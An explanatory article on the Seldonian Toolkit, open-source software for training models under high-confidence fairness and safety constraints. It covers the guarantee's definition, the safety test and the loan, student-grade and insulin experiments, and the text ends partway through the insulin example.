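# The Seldonian Toolkit: software for training models under high-confidence safety and fairness constraints

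## What the toolkit is and what it guarantees

The Seldonian Toolkit is a set of open-source Python libraries for training machine-learning models under constraints that the user sets in advance. Philip Thomas's research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and its collaborators released the first alpha version in 2022. A user supplies a dataset, a type of model, one or more constraints stating what the model must not do, and a tolerated probability of failure for each. The software trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. It then returns either the model or the message "No Solution Found" (NSF). Typical constraints cap the gap between two groups' error rates, or rule out changes to an insulin dose that would make low blood sugar more common.

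The theory is older than the software. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the definition in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and tried it on regression and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. The 2019 version in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, added classification and is the usual reference.

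### Why an accurate model can misbehave

An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the model that scores best on some objective, usually accuracy, and nothing in that search rules out unfair or dangerous behavior. Thomas and colleagues show this with an invented hiring problem. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each applicant's résumé score equals their aptitude plus random noise. They simulated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted a straight line to each by least squares, the standard method. On average, the predicted aptitudes were too low for group A and too high for group B. The groups' mean errors differed by an average of 0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

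The fitted lines did not use group membership, so hiding it from the algorithm would not fix the problem. More data would not fix it either. With unlimited data, the fitted line predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score. An average applicant from group A scores 1 and gets a prediction of 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. An average applicant from group B scores −1 and gets −2/3, which is 1/3 too high. The gap of 2/3 between these errors comes from the objective itself, because the line with the smallest squared error treats the groups differently.

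A common fix is to add the gap, multiplied by a weight λ, to the objective as a penalty. In the hiring example, a weight of about 4.9 brought the average gap down to 0.1. The researchers could find that weight because they had invented the distribution and could simulate as much data as they needed, which a user with one dataset cannot do. The penalty also reduces the gap only in the training data. If that dataset is small, a model can show no gap in it and still produce a large one among new applicants.

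The toolkit offers a probability rather than a certainty because of this last difficulty, luck in the sample. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* explains the point with an example about loans. A lender wants a model that, among people who would repay, does not turn down one group more often than another. Removing race and gender from the inputs does not achieve this, since zip code, income and university are all correlated with them. The lender can instead look at past borrowers who did repay, count how often the model wrongly predicts a default in each group, and compare the two rates.

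A model can look fairer in a sample than it really is, though. Suppose a model would wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers in one group and 16% in the other, and the lender tests it on 200 good borrowers from each. Roughly one time in eight, the two observed rates will be within two percentage points of each other and the model will look fair. With 2,000 borrowers from each group, the chance drops below one in 10,000. No sample is large enough to reduce it to zero, so data can give the lender only an upper limit on the chance of being wrong.

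### The definition

A *Seldonian algorithm* is a learning algorithm that satisfies the following condition for every constraint i that the user has set:

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the whole dataset that goes into the algorithm, not a single row of it. Any random numbers that the algorithm draws count as part of D.
- a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model that it returns when it runs on D.
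- gᵢ is a function that assigns a number to each possible model. A value above zero means that the model behaves in the undesirable way, and a value of zero or less means that it does not.
- δᵢ is the largest probability of a violation that the user will accept. The toolkit's documentation often calls δ the "confidence level", although the confidence in the ordinary sense is 1 − δ.
- i runs from 1 to n, the number of constraints.

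Together gᵢ and δᵢ make up a *behavioral constraint*. For the lender, g is the absolute difference between the two groups' false positive rates, minus a tolerance ε. A false positive here is a prediction of default for a borrower who would repay. With ε at 0.05, the model in the example above has g = 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, which is a violation. The rates in g are the true rates in the population the data came from, so the lender cannot calculate g for any model. The lender only has to define g, and the algorithm estimates it from data.

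The dataset D is the only random quantity in the condition, so the probability applies to the procedure, not to any single model. A particular set of weights either satisfies g ≤ 0 or does not, and it makes no sense to say that it does so with 95% probability. Thomas and colleagues ask the reader to imagine drawing many complete datasets from the same source and running the algorithm once on each. With δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of those runs would return a model that violates the constraint. The guarantee for a confidence interval has the same form.

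The definition constrains the one model that the algorithm returns. They also considered a seemingly weaker requirement, under which the algorithm could return any model that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. This fails because each unsafe model has a chance of up to δ of looking safe, and an algorithm searching many models for the best score may select one that looks safe only by chance. Over a set of |Θ| possible models, the probability of returning an unsafe one can be as large as δ|Θ|, or 1 if that product exceeds 1. At δ = 0.05, twenty possible models are enough to remove all protection.

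The user may include a second probability in g, which is easy to confuse with δ. For a tumor classifier, the user might define g so that missing more than 0.1% of malignant tumors is a violation. If δ is 0.05, at most 5% of datasets lead to a model with a miss rate above 0.1%. δ therefore limits how often training produces a bad model, not how often a model misses tumors. In a 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues treat this distinction as the main difference from chance-constrained programming, an older technique that limits the probability of harm from a given solution but usually requires knowing the distribution of the data.

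The guarantee applies to each constraint separately. With five constraints at δ = 0.05, the chance that the returned model violates at least one of them can be as high as 25%. To get a joint guarantee, the user can combine the conditions in a single constraint.

The algorithm's designer is responsible for ensuring that it meets the condition. In the full formulation, which Thomas and colleagues call a Seldonian optimization problem, the designer looks for the best-performing algorithm among all those that meet the condition. Finding the best one is generally intractable, so an algorithm only has to meet the condition and be designed to perform well to count as Seldonian. The user, who may be a doctor or a loan officer with no training in statistics, then chooses g and δ.

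The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation* who predicts the future of societies statistically. Asimov's three laws of robotics, which belong to the same fictional universe, are absolute. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction, and no machine could be certain of obeying it. The researchers think Seldon's problem would probably have needed probabilistic constraints.

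### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

To meet the condition exactly, an algorithm needs a statistical bound that holds for any distribution of data. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard choice. It assumes only that the data points are independent and that the measured values stay within a known range, but it requires a lot of data. To place an upper bound one percentage point above a measured error rate at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 data points. Student's t-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed, requires about 2,400 when the rate is near 10%.

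An algorithm that relies on the t-test, or on another approximation such as the bootstrap, is *quasi-Seldonian*. Its guarantee depends on assumptions that are reasonable but possibly false, so its true failure probability may be somewhat above δ. Thomas and colleagues defend using these approximations because medical research does the same even where the risks are high, but they ask designers to state the assumptions openly. They also object to calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian on the condition that it is applied only to normally distributed means, since real means are only approximately normal. A UMass Amherst tutorial on writing Seldonian algorithms from scratch builds a quasi-Seldonian one, because these tend to be more practical and to need less data.

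### No Solution Found

Users choose the constraints, so they can choose ones that no model can satisfy. In the hiring example, no model can give both groups nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors, because the groups' true averages differ by 2. Users can also choose constraints that a model can satisfy but supply too little data to confirm that it does. In either case, an algorithm that had to return a model could not keep its guarantee.

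The definition therefore counts NSF as a possible output and requires that g(NSF) never be above zero. The toolkit sets it to zero. This is a convention, justified by how people are likely to use the software. If a bank already has a way of deciding on loans, or a patient already has a dosing rule, NSF means keeping it, so the algorithm has made nothing worse. The existing arrangement may still be bad. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable where no fallback exists and someone must decide anyway.

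Returning NSF ("No Solution Found") never counts as a failure, so an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian, with a failure rate of zero, even though it is useless. Being Seldonian does not guarantee that an algorithm will return a model often, or that the model will be good.

It also matters for how a user should read δ. The guarantee counts all runs, including those that end in NSF. What a user with a freshly trained model in hand would like to know is different, namely how likely a *returned* model is to violate the constraint. The two are related by a simple division:

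Pr(violation, given that a model came back) ≤ δ / Pr(a model comes back)

Suppose δ = 0.05 and an algorithm returns a model in 100 of 1,000 runs and "No Solution Found" (NSF) in the other 900. The guarantee allows 50 violations across all 1,000 runs. Only returned models can violate the constraint, so up to half of the 100 returned models could do so. If the algorithm returns a model in 5% of runs or fewer, the guarantee allows every returned model to violate the constraint.

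These are worst cases, and an algorithm may do far better, but the extreme case can occur. Suppose the user in the hiring example writes the two incompatible demands into one constraint with δ = 0.05. The algorithm may still return a model in up to 5% of runs, and all of those models break the constraint because no model can satisfy it. When the algorithm returns a model in almost every run, the limit on the share of returned models that break the constraint is close to δ. A user who wants to read "95% confidence" as a statement about returned models therefore needs to know the *solution rate*, the share of repeated runs that return a model.

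The bound also applies only to a single run. Each time someone gets NSF, adjusts the settings and tries again on the same data, they add another chance of failure. The toolkit's developers give the example of two runs at δ = 0.1, which together can have a 20% risk of failure.

### The software and its makers

The toolkit has three parts. The core library, the Engine, splits the data in two, trains a model on one part (*candidate selection*) and checks the constraints on the other (*the safety test*). According to the toolkit's *Overview* of the Engine, one call runs the whole procedure and returns whether the model passed, along with either the model's weights or the string "NSF". The Engine handles regression, classification and reinforcement learning from previously collected data. It works with parametric models, such as linear regression and neural networks, which have a set of numerical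 weights to adjust. It does not train random forests or support vector machines, but users can still compare their results with such models, according to the toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*.

The Experiments library makes that comparison. It runs the Engine many times on datasets of different sizes and plots the model's performance, the solution rate and the *failure rate*, which is the share of runs that return a violating model. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, demonstrates the library on synthetic house prices, requiring predictions to be about equally accurate in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model and always violated the constraint. The Seldonian algorithm returned only NSF until it had about 1,000 data points. After that, its models had larger errors than ordinary regression but never violated the constraint.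 The data were designed to show this trade-off, so the size of the loss in accuracy is a poor guide to other problems.

The third part is a browser-based graphical interface for writing the constraints that the Engine applies in training. Users build a constraint by dragging blocks, such as "positive rate" and "male", into a formula, or start from one of five common fairness definitions.

Hoag and colleagues presented the toolkit in 2023 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They describe it as "a usable implementation of a previously-published algorithm" and state that the algorithm is not one of their contributions. Their claimed contributions are support for writing custom constraints, training under them and evaluating the results. In the abstract, they promise "provably safe and fair" machine learning. That phrase is accurate only with the definition's qualifications,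 because the proof concerns a probability and, with a quasi-Seldonian bound, also depends on the approximation.

Austin Hoag, the first author, says in *About me* that he was the toolkit's lead engineer, employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit. He has since moved to the AI ethics team at Sony AI, according to its profile *Austin Hoag*. His four co-authors, James Kostas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Philip Thomas and Yuriy Brun, were at the University of Massachusetts, and the last three had also worked on the *Science* paper. Three grants from the US National Science Foundation and a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the work. National Science Foundation grants also funded the *Science* paper, along with a gift from the software company Adobe and a grant from the education department's research institute.

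## Stating a constraint and training a model under it

The first thing a user writes is the *constraint string*, a line of text that defines g. Suppose a lender wants a model to flag men and women as high credit risks at similar rates. The string is:

`abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`

PR stands for "positive rate", the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive class, here high credit risk. The vertical bar acts as a filter, so `(PR | [M])` is the positive rate among men. M and F are columns of ones and zeros in the dataset, and the user must list them as sensitive attributes in a separate metadata file. The full string limits the gap between the two rates to 15 percentage points. Fairness researchers call this requirement *demographic parity*.

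According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation, a constraint string can contain numbers, the four arithmetic operators, the functions min, max, abs and exp, and "measure functions" such as the positive rate, the false positive rate (FPR) or the mean squared error. A filter can combine several attributes, so `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` caps the false positive rate for women in the first of the dataset's race classes. Users can write the inequality in either direction. If they leave it out, the Engine assumes "<= 0". A string with two inequalities or a bare "<" produces an error.

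### Choosing a definition of fairness

The Seldonian Toolkit's graphical interface has buttons for five definitions of fairness in classification, according to the *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation*. Demographic parity compares the groups' positive rates by difference, and disparate impact compares them by ratio. Equal opportunity requires similar false negative rates, predictive equality requires similar false positive rates, and equalized odds requires both.

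These definitions can conflict. Suppose a fraction b of a group are high credit risks, and the model flags a share t of them and a share f of the rest. The group's positive rate is then bt + (1 − b)f. Under exact equalized odds, t and f are the same in both groups, so the gap between the positive rates is (b₁ − b₂)(t − f). If half of one group and a fifth of the other are high risks, a fairly good model with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a gap of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds the 15-point limit. Under equalized odds, the gap can shrink only if t and f move closer together, which makes the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

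When the Seldonian Toolkit developers predicted students' college grades from application materials, they encountered the same conflict as in the hiring example, between equal average predictions and equal average errors. They do not endorse a particular definition of fairness. They think social scientists, domain experts, fairness researchers, members of the affected communities and perhaps lawmakers should choose the definition, rather than individual computer scientists.

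### Turning the string into a bound

The safety test needs an upper bound on g. For a simple average, such as one group's positive rate, Student's t-test gives one:

upper bound = m + t × s / √n

Here m is the average in the data, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of rows. The multiplier t depends on δ and, slightly, on n. For large n, t is about 1.28 at δ = 0.1 and 1.65 at δ = 0.05. Subtracting the same margin from m gives a lower bound.

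The formula does not apply directly to the absolute difference between two rates, because that difference is not a simple average over rows. Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the *Science* paper, proposed a workaround, which UMass' *Advanced Topics* explains. The software turns the string into a *parse tree*, with basic quantities such as the male positive rate at the ends of the branches and arithmetic operations where the branches join. It computes an interval for each basic quantity, then combines the intervals one operation at a time to get an interval for g.

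Suppose the male positive rate lies between 0.30 and 0.38 and the female rate between 0.25 and 0.31. The calculation for demographic parity runs as follows:

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Male positive rate | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Female positive rate | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Male rate minus female rate | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Absolute difference | 0 | 0.13 |
| g (absolute difference minus 0.15) | −0.15 | −0.02 |

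The largest possible difference pairs the highest male rate with the lowest female rate. Even then g is −0.02, so the model passes.

The same intervals fail a test of disparate impact. The test is usually written as the string `0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]),(PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))`, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. At the midpoints of the intervals, the ratio is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, which meets the requirement. But the ratio could be as low as 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66, so the upper bound on g is 0.14.

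The result is reliable only if all the intervals hold at once, so the Engine divides δ among them. By default, each distinct basic quantity gets an equal share, as the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* page documents, but users can set the shares by hand. With δ = 0.05, each of the two positive rates in demographic parity gets 0.025. This constraint needs both ends of both intervals. If each rate's share is split evenly between its two ends, each of the four bounds has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. A quantity that appears twice in a string, as both rates do in disparate impact, counts only once. The Engine computes only the bounds it needs, so for a cap on the mean squared error it computes only the upper bound.

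This method can handle almost any formula, but it needs a lot of data. At δ = 0.05, the intervals in the table would require about 700 men and 1,100 women in the safety data. The method also assumes the worst case for both groups at once, so their margins of 0.04 and 0.03 add up to 0.07. A direct test of the difference between two independent groups would have a margin of about 0.05 at the same confidence.

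### Splitting the data and selecting a candidate

Once the constraint is set, the Engine divides the dataset into *candidate data*, which it uses to train a model, and *safety data*, which it keeps for the test. The tutorials put 40% of the rows in the candidate data and 60% in the safety data, a split that UMass's *Safety Test* describes as arbitrary. Too little candidate data produces a poor model, and too little safety data makes the bounds too wide for even a good model to pass. The Engine now includes a function that searches for a good split. UMass's own code takes the first 40% of the rows without shuffling, which is harmless for randomly generated data but would be a mistake with a file sorted by date or group.

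The next stage, *candidate selection*, trains one model. It searches for the most accurate model that is predicted to pass the safety test, because a model chosen only for accuracy would often fail, and the run would end in "No Solution Found" (NSF). To predict the result, it uses the t-test formula with the average and standard deviation computed from the candidate data, but with n set to the size of the safety data, which is known in advance.

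This prediction tends to be too optimistic because the search favors models that happen to look good on the candidate data. To correct for this, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* doubles the margin, so a model must satisfy m + 2 × t × s / √n ≤ 0. The tutorial calls this "a hack". The Engine also uses a factor of two by default. With 400 rows of candidate data, 600 of safety data and δ = 0.1, a model exactly on the predicted limit would pass about half the time without the doubling and about 79% of the time with it. Overfitting lowers both figures. The factor doesn't affect the guarantee, since the safety test uses the ordinary margin. It affects only how often the user gets a model and how much accuracy that model loses.

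The Engine can carry out the search in two ways. The first is gradient descent on a *Lagrangian*, a function that adds the constraints to the training loss:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + Σ λᵢ ĝᵢ(θ)

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, f is the loss, ĝᵢ is the predicted upper bound on the i-th constraint, and λᵢ is a weight of zero or more. Each step changes θ to reduce L, and raises λᵢ if the model looks likely to violate the constraint or lowers it if the model looks safe. The Engine therefore adjusts the weight during training, whereas the penalty in the hiring example had a fixed weight that someone had to find. When accuracy and the constraint conflict, the search can swing between safe and unsafe models. The developers report that momentum, which smooths successive steps, reduced this problem in every case they tried.

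The alternative is a *barrier function*, which works with optimizers that cannot handle constraints directly. In UMass' *Candidate Selection*, a model that looks safe gets its normal score, the negative of its mean squared error. A model that looks unsafe gets −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bounds exceed zero, which steers the search toward safety. The constant has to be lower than the score of any acceptable model. −100,000 would not be low enough for predicting house prices in dollars, where squared errors can run into the millions. The Engine offers its barrier method only for regression and classification, not for reinforcement learning.

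According to its *Changelog*, the Seldonian Toolkit now supports decision trees and random forests in addition to the kinds of model described on its home page. For these, the Engine tunes the probabilities at the trees' leaves.

### The safety test

Candidate selection returns a model even if it is unlikely to pass the safety test. The safety test then computes the upper bound on each constraint from the safety data, and the model passes only if every bound is zero or less.

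The guarantee depends on keeping the two datasets separate. The model is fixed once candidate selection finishes, and the safety data are a fresh sample that had no influence on it. If the model is unsafe, a valid bound comes out at zero or less with probability at most δ, so the overall chance of returning an unsafe model is at most δ, however candidate selection found it. If the safety data had also been used to choose the model, the search could have picked one that only looked safe on those rows, and the bound would no longer hold.

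The value of n also has to be right. For the male positive rate, n is the number of men in the safety data, not the total number of people. The developers fixed a bug that gave the wrong n in some edge cases, so users of early versions have a reason to upgrade.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* shows a complete run on 1,000 artificial data points. Each x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and y equals x plus noise with the same standard deviation. The task is to predict y from x with a straight line. The constraints require the mean squared error to be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, each with δ = 0.1. The developers include the minimum error, which no one would want in practice, because it conflicts with accuracy, as many fairness constraints do.

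The Engine trained on 400 points for 200 steps and returned a line with an intercept of 0.169 and a slope of 0.174. On the 600 safety points, the mean squared error was 1.61. The upper bound was −0.245 for "1.25 minus the error" and −0.271 for "the error minus 2.0", which puts the error between about 1.49 and 1.73. Each limit holds with about 90% confidence, so both hold together with at least about 80% confidence.

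The data come from a known formula, so the true error of any line is 1 + a² + (1 − b)², where a is the intercept and b is the slope. For the returned line this gives 1.71, which satisfies both constraints and lies just inside the upper end of the interval. The most accurate line, with intercept 0 and slope 1, has an error of 1.0, which is below the required minimum.

The model was less accurate than it had to be. With the doubled margin, candidate selection should have accepted lines with an error as low as about 1.47 on the candidate data, but it chose one with an error of 1.56. UMass's from-scratch version of the problem, which uses 5,000 points and the barrier method, returned a line with a true error of about 1.34, almost exactly the lowest its doubled margin allows. Part of the improvement comes from the extra data, which narrow the margin, and part from a more thorough search.

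### The t-test and Hoeffding's inequality

The t-test makes this algorithm quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality would make it fully Seldonian, but with a wider margin. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With a measured rate of 0.3, 600 rows and δ = 0.05, the t-test's margin is about 0.031 and Hoeffding's is about 0.050. Hoeffding's inequality also needs a known range, so it does not apply directly to the squared error in the regression example, which has no upper limit.

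The t-test's normal approximation is usually good with hundreds of rows, but it can fail for rare events. Suppose a constraint allows an error in at most 0.3% of cases, and the model's true error rate is 0.4%. About 9% of samples of 600 rows will contain no errors. The standard deviation in such a sample is zero, so the t-test adds no margin and the model passes. With δ = 0.05, the user accepted a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, and the actual chance is almost twice that. Hoeffding's inequality would still add a margin of 0.050, so the model would fail. However, every safe model would fail too, because 600 rows are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.3% by that method.

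Hoag and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as an example of the bounds that the safety test can use. But *Tutorial C* describes its algorithm as "technically" quasi-Seldonian, and another tutorial, which repeats experiments from the *Science* paper, omits the fully Seldonian classifier because the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. A Hoeffding bound was listed first among the features planned for spring 2023 in the toolkit's *Coming soon*.

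The developers do not appear to have added a bound for ordinary rates and averages that avoids assuming normality. None appears in the changelog or in the function index of the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation*, where the documented method for these quantities is the t-test. One built-in quantity, the average of the worst tenth of squared errors, has its own bounds from a 2019 paper by Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller. A user who needs a guarantee for ordinary rates and averages without the normality assumption would have to program the bound, which the Engine permits through custom quantities in the parse tree.

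### What to do after "No Solution Found"

The Engine does not report why it returned NSF. The search may have stopped too early, there may be too little data, or the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The training log helps distinguish these causes. It records the loss, the weights λ and the predicted bounds at every step, and whether the search found any model predicted to pass. If the predicted bounds never drop below zero, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* recommends more steps or different learning rates. If that does not help, the user probably needs more data or a looser constraint.

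The size of the shortfall shows roughly how much more data is needed. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. Suppose the gap between two groups' positive rates is 0.12, the margin is 0.07 and the limit is 0.15. To keep the gap plus the margin within the limit, the margin has to fall to 0.03, which takes more than five times the data. If the gap itself is above 0.15, more data will probably not help, and the user needs a different model or limit.

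Each rerun of the whole procedure on the same data can raise the risk of returning a model that violates the constraint by as much as δ, so the risk over k runs can reach min(1, kδ). With δ = 0.1, the risk can reach 50% over five runs, and no guarantee remains after ten. Using an independent dataset for each run lowers the limit to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is still 41% for five runs. A user who expects to need three runs can set δ to a third of the intended value for each. At an intended δ of 0.05, this makes the margin about 30% wider.

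Even a risk of at most kδ is guaranteed only if the user learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. The Engine can also display the bounds from the safety test. A user who adjusts the next model to improve those bounds is in effect training on the safety data, and the risk may then exceed kδ.

Tuning is safer before the safety test than after it. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.seldonian_algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm* page lists separate Engine commands for candidate selection and the safety test. A user can repeat candidate selection as often as necessary, reading only the training log, and then run the safety test once. The repeats do not count toward k because they do not use the safety data. If the test fails, UMass advises collecting entirely new safety data before running another.

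## What the fairness and insulin examples show

A single run of the Engine returns either a model or "No Solution Found" (NSF), which does not show how often the procedure would return a model that violates the constraint. The Experiments library estimates this rate by running the whole procedure many times. The toolkit's developers have used it on loan applications, student grades and insulin doses, and they report no violations by the Seldonian algorithm in any of the three examples.

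### How the Experiments library works

The user chooses the number of trials and the data sizes to test. For regression and classification, the library creates one new dataset per trial by drawing rows at random from the original, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. To test a size of 100 rows, the library runs the Engine on the first 100 rows of each new dataset. It then evaluates each returned model on a reference dataset, which the developers call the "ground truth".

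The Seldonian Toolkit documentation calls the results the "Three Plots". They show performance, solution rate and failure rate, each against the amount of data. The library uses the reference data to decide whether a model violates the constraint. A dotted line on the failure rate plot marks δ.

The horizontal axis shows the total amount of candidate and safety data, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate plots.PlotGenerator* page. In the loan example, a value of 1,000 means 400 rows for training and 600 for the safety test.

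When data is scarce, a low failure rate may only mean that most trials ended in NSF. The performance plot leaves out those trials, so when the solution rate is low, the plot shows only the few models that passed.

The number of trials also limits what an observed failure rate of zero can prove. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 5.8% would still show no failures in about one of every 20 experiments with 50 trials each. The table gives the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, when no failures are observed in the numbers of trials used in the examples below.

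| Trials at each data size | Example | Highest true failure rate consistent with zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deep network | 26% |
| 50 | Loans, and the grades rerun | 5.8% |
| 100 | Insulin | 3.0% |
| 200 | Insulin, 2019 paper | 1.5% |
| 250 | Grades, 2019 paper | 1.2% |

With δ = 0.05, 50 trials without a failure are slightly too few to show that the failure rate is below δ; 59 are needed. Combining trials from different data sizes helps less than it might seem, because the library uses the same resampled datasets at every size and many of the smallest runs end in NSF.

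### Loans

The loan example uses the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers and labels each as a high or low credit risk. The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The constraint limits disparate impact, with the minimum ratio raised from the usual 0.8 to 0.9. The experiment used a δ of 0.05 and ran 50 trials at each of 15 data sizes.

The fairness example compares the Seldonian algorithm with ordinary logistic regression, a classifier that guesses at random, and Fairlearn, an open-source library for training fairer models. The Seldonian algorithm never violated the fairness constraint. Logistic regression and Fairlearn needed less data to return a model, but their models often violated it. The random classifier never violated it either, because it gives everyone a 50% chance of a high-risk label. A model can therefore satisfy the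 constraint without being useful, so the failure rate means little without the performance plot.

As the amount of data approached 1,000 rows, the Seldonian models performed almost as well as ordinary logistic regression. But the solution rate never reached 1, even with the whole dataset. The fairness limit is strict for so few people. If the model flags 30% of one group, it must flag at least 27% of the other, and the safety test has only 600 rows to confirm that the gap is that small.

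#### The reference data

The reference dataset in this example is the original 1,000 rows, from which the library also draws its trial datasets. The experiment in effect treats these 1,000 people as the whole population. Each trial dataset is a random sample from that population, so the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm's statistics.

Resampling is a weaker test of how a model would treat new applicants. At the largest size, the 400 rows of candidate data contain about 330 different people, so the model has trained on about a third of the people the library then uses to evaluate it. A real lender's model would have seen almost none of its future applicants and would probably perform somewhat worse. The Seldonian Toolkit developers acknowledge that resampling does not give the true failure rate on a user's problem, but they consider its estimate reasonable.

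A more basic fault is that nobody can determine a customer's sex from the data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, reports this along with severe coding errors in the original documentation. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married. The toolkit's developers put everyone with that code in the female group, so that group includes single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, found that this mistake is common in fairness research and continued for years after the correction. The example still shows that the algorithm can limit the gap between two groups, but not that the resulting model treats men and women alike.

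The customers also don't represent current borrowers well. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately includes a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had.

#### The comparison with Fairlearn

Fairlearn could not express the developers' constraint, which compares the two groups with each other. For yes-or-no predictions, Fairlearn compares one group's rate with the average for everyone. The developers first ran Fairlearn with four different limits, and its models often violated their constraint at all four. They then rewrote their constraint to match Fairlearn's and repeated the experiment, with very similar results.

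The rewritten constraint is easier to satisfy than the original. Suppose men make up 70% of the customers and the model flags 30% of men and 41% of women. The overall rate is then about 33%, and the men's rate is about 90% of that, so the model only just passes. The original constraint compares the men's rate with the women's, which gives a ratio of about 0.73, a clear violation. A mismatch in definitions therefore cannot explain Fairlearn's frequent failures on the easier version.

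Fairlearn tries to satisfy the constraint on the training data but does not guarantee that the constraint will hold on new data. A model that only just meets a limit in training will exceed it on other data about half the time, or more often if it has overfitted. The Seldonian algorithm leaves a margin and discards any model that fails the safety test. The comparison shows the value of the margin and the test, but not that Fairlearn trains worse models.

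A fairer comparison would apply the same safety test to Fairlearn's models. The guarantee would then cover them too, as long as Fairlearn had not trained on the safety data. This comparison could show which method passes more often and with better accuracy, which we can't tell from the loan or grades examples.

### Student grades

The grades example repeats an experiment from the 2019 *Science* paper on a much larger dataset. Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores from each of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict the student's grade point average over three semesters. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference between these errors was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*. The researchers' Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 and never returned NSF.

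They then changed the task to predicting whether a student would average at least 3.0, and applied five definitions of fairness one at a time, each with δ = 0.05. Disparate impact required a ratio of at least 0.8. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality each allowed a gap of up to 0.2 between men and women, and equalized odds allowed the gaps in false positive and false negative rates to total at most 0.35. Over 250 trials at each data size, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five definitions. Fairlearn and another fairness method, Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

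The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* repeats the classification experiment with the toolkit in place of the researchers' original code. The developers aimed to reproduce the general trends, not the exact numbers, and changed several things:

| | 2019 paper | Rerun with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Trials at each data size | 250 | 50 |
| Seldonian algorithms | Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian | Quasi-Seldonian only |
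| Model | Linear classifier | Logistic regression |
| Search method | Black-box search, without gradients | Gradient descent |
| Fairlearn version | 0.2.0 | 0.7.0 |

As in 2019, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed more data than the other methods but was the only one that met all five constraints at every data size. It reached its best accuracy and a solution rate of 1 with slightly less data than in 2019, which the developers attribute to the new search method. In the loan example, the solution rate never reached 1. The grades example has over 40 times as many people and looser limits, so a model can pass its safety test much more easily.

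The comparison with Fairlearn changed more. In 2019, Fairlearn's models never reached the best accuracy. The developers could not run that version because it is incompatible with the Python versions the toolkit needs, so they used version 0.7.0, which came close to the best accuracy at almost any data size. Its models still violated the constraints, and at most data sizes they had a high probability of violating the disparate impact constraint.

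This removes one of the two advantages that the *Science* paper reported over Fairlearn. With little data, a user has to choose between an accurate Fairlearn model with no guarantee and a Seldonian algorithm that may return nothing. The rerun also used Fairlearn settings of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, to match the paper. If these are limits on the difference between two rates, 1.0 allows any gap, so violations at that setting are expected.

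### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood glucose from rising too far. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Many patients work out the dose with a formula called a bolus calculator:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF

A doctor sets two numbers, CR and CF, for each patient. CR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the drop in blood glucose that one unit produces. If CR is 10, CF is 20 and the target is 108 mg/dL, a patient whose glucose is 148 mg/dL and who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate injects 6 units for the meal and 2 to bring glucose down to the target, or 8 in total. A lower CR means a larger dose.

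In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a doctor proposes ranges of 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. Each day the simulated patient uses a pair of values drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm looks for a smaller square of values within them, with a third of the area, that gives better results. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. The doctor's ranges define the old policy and the smaller square defines the new one.

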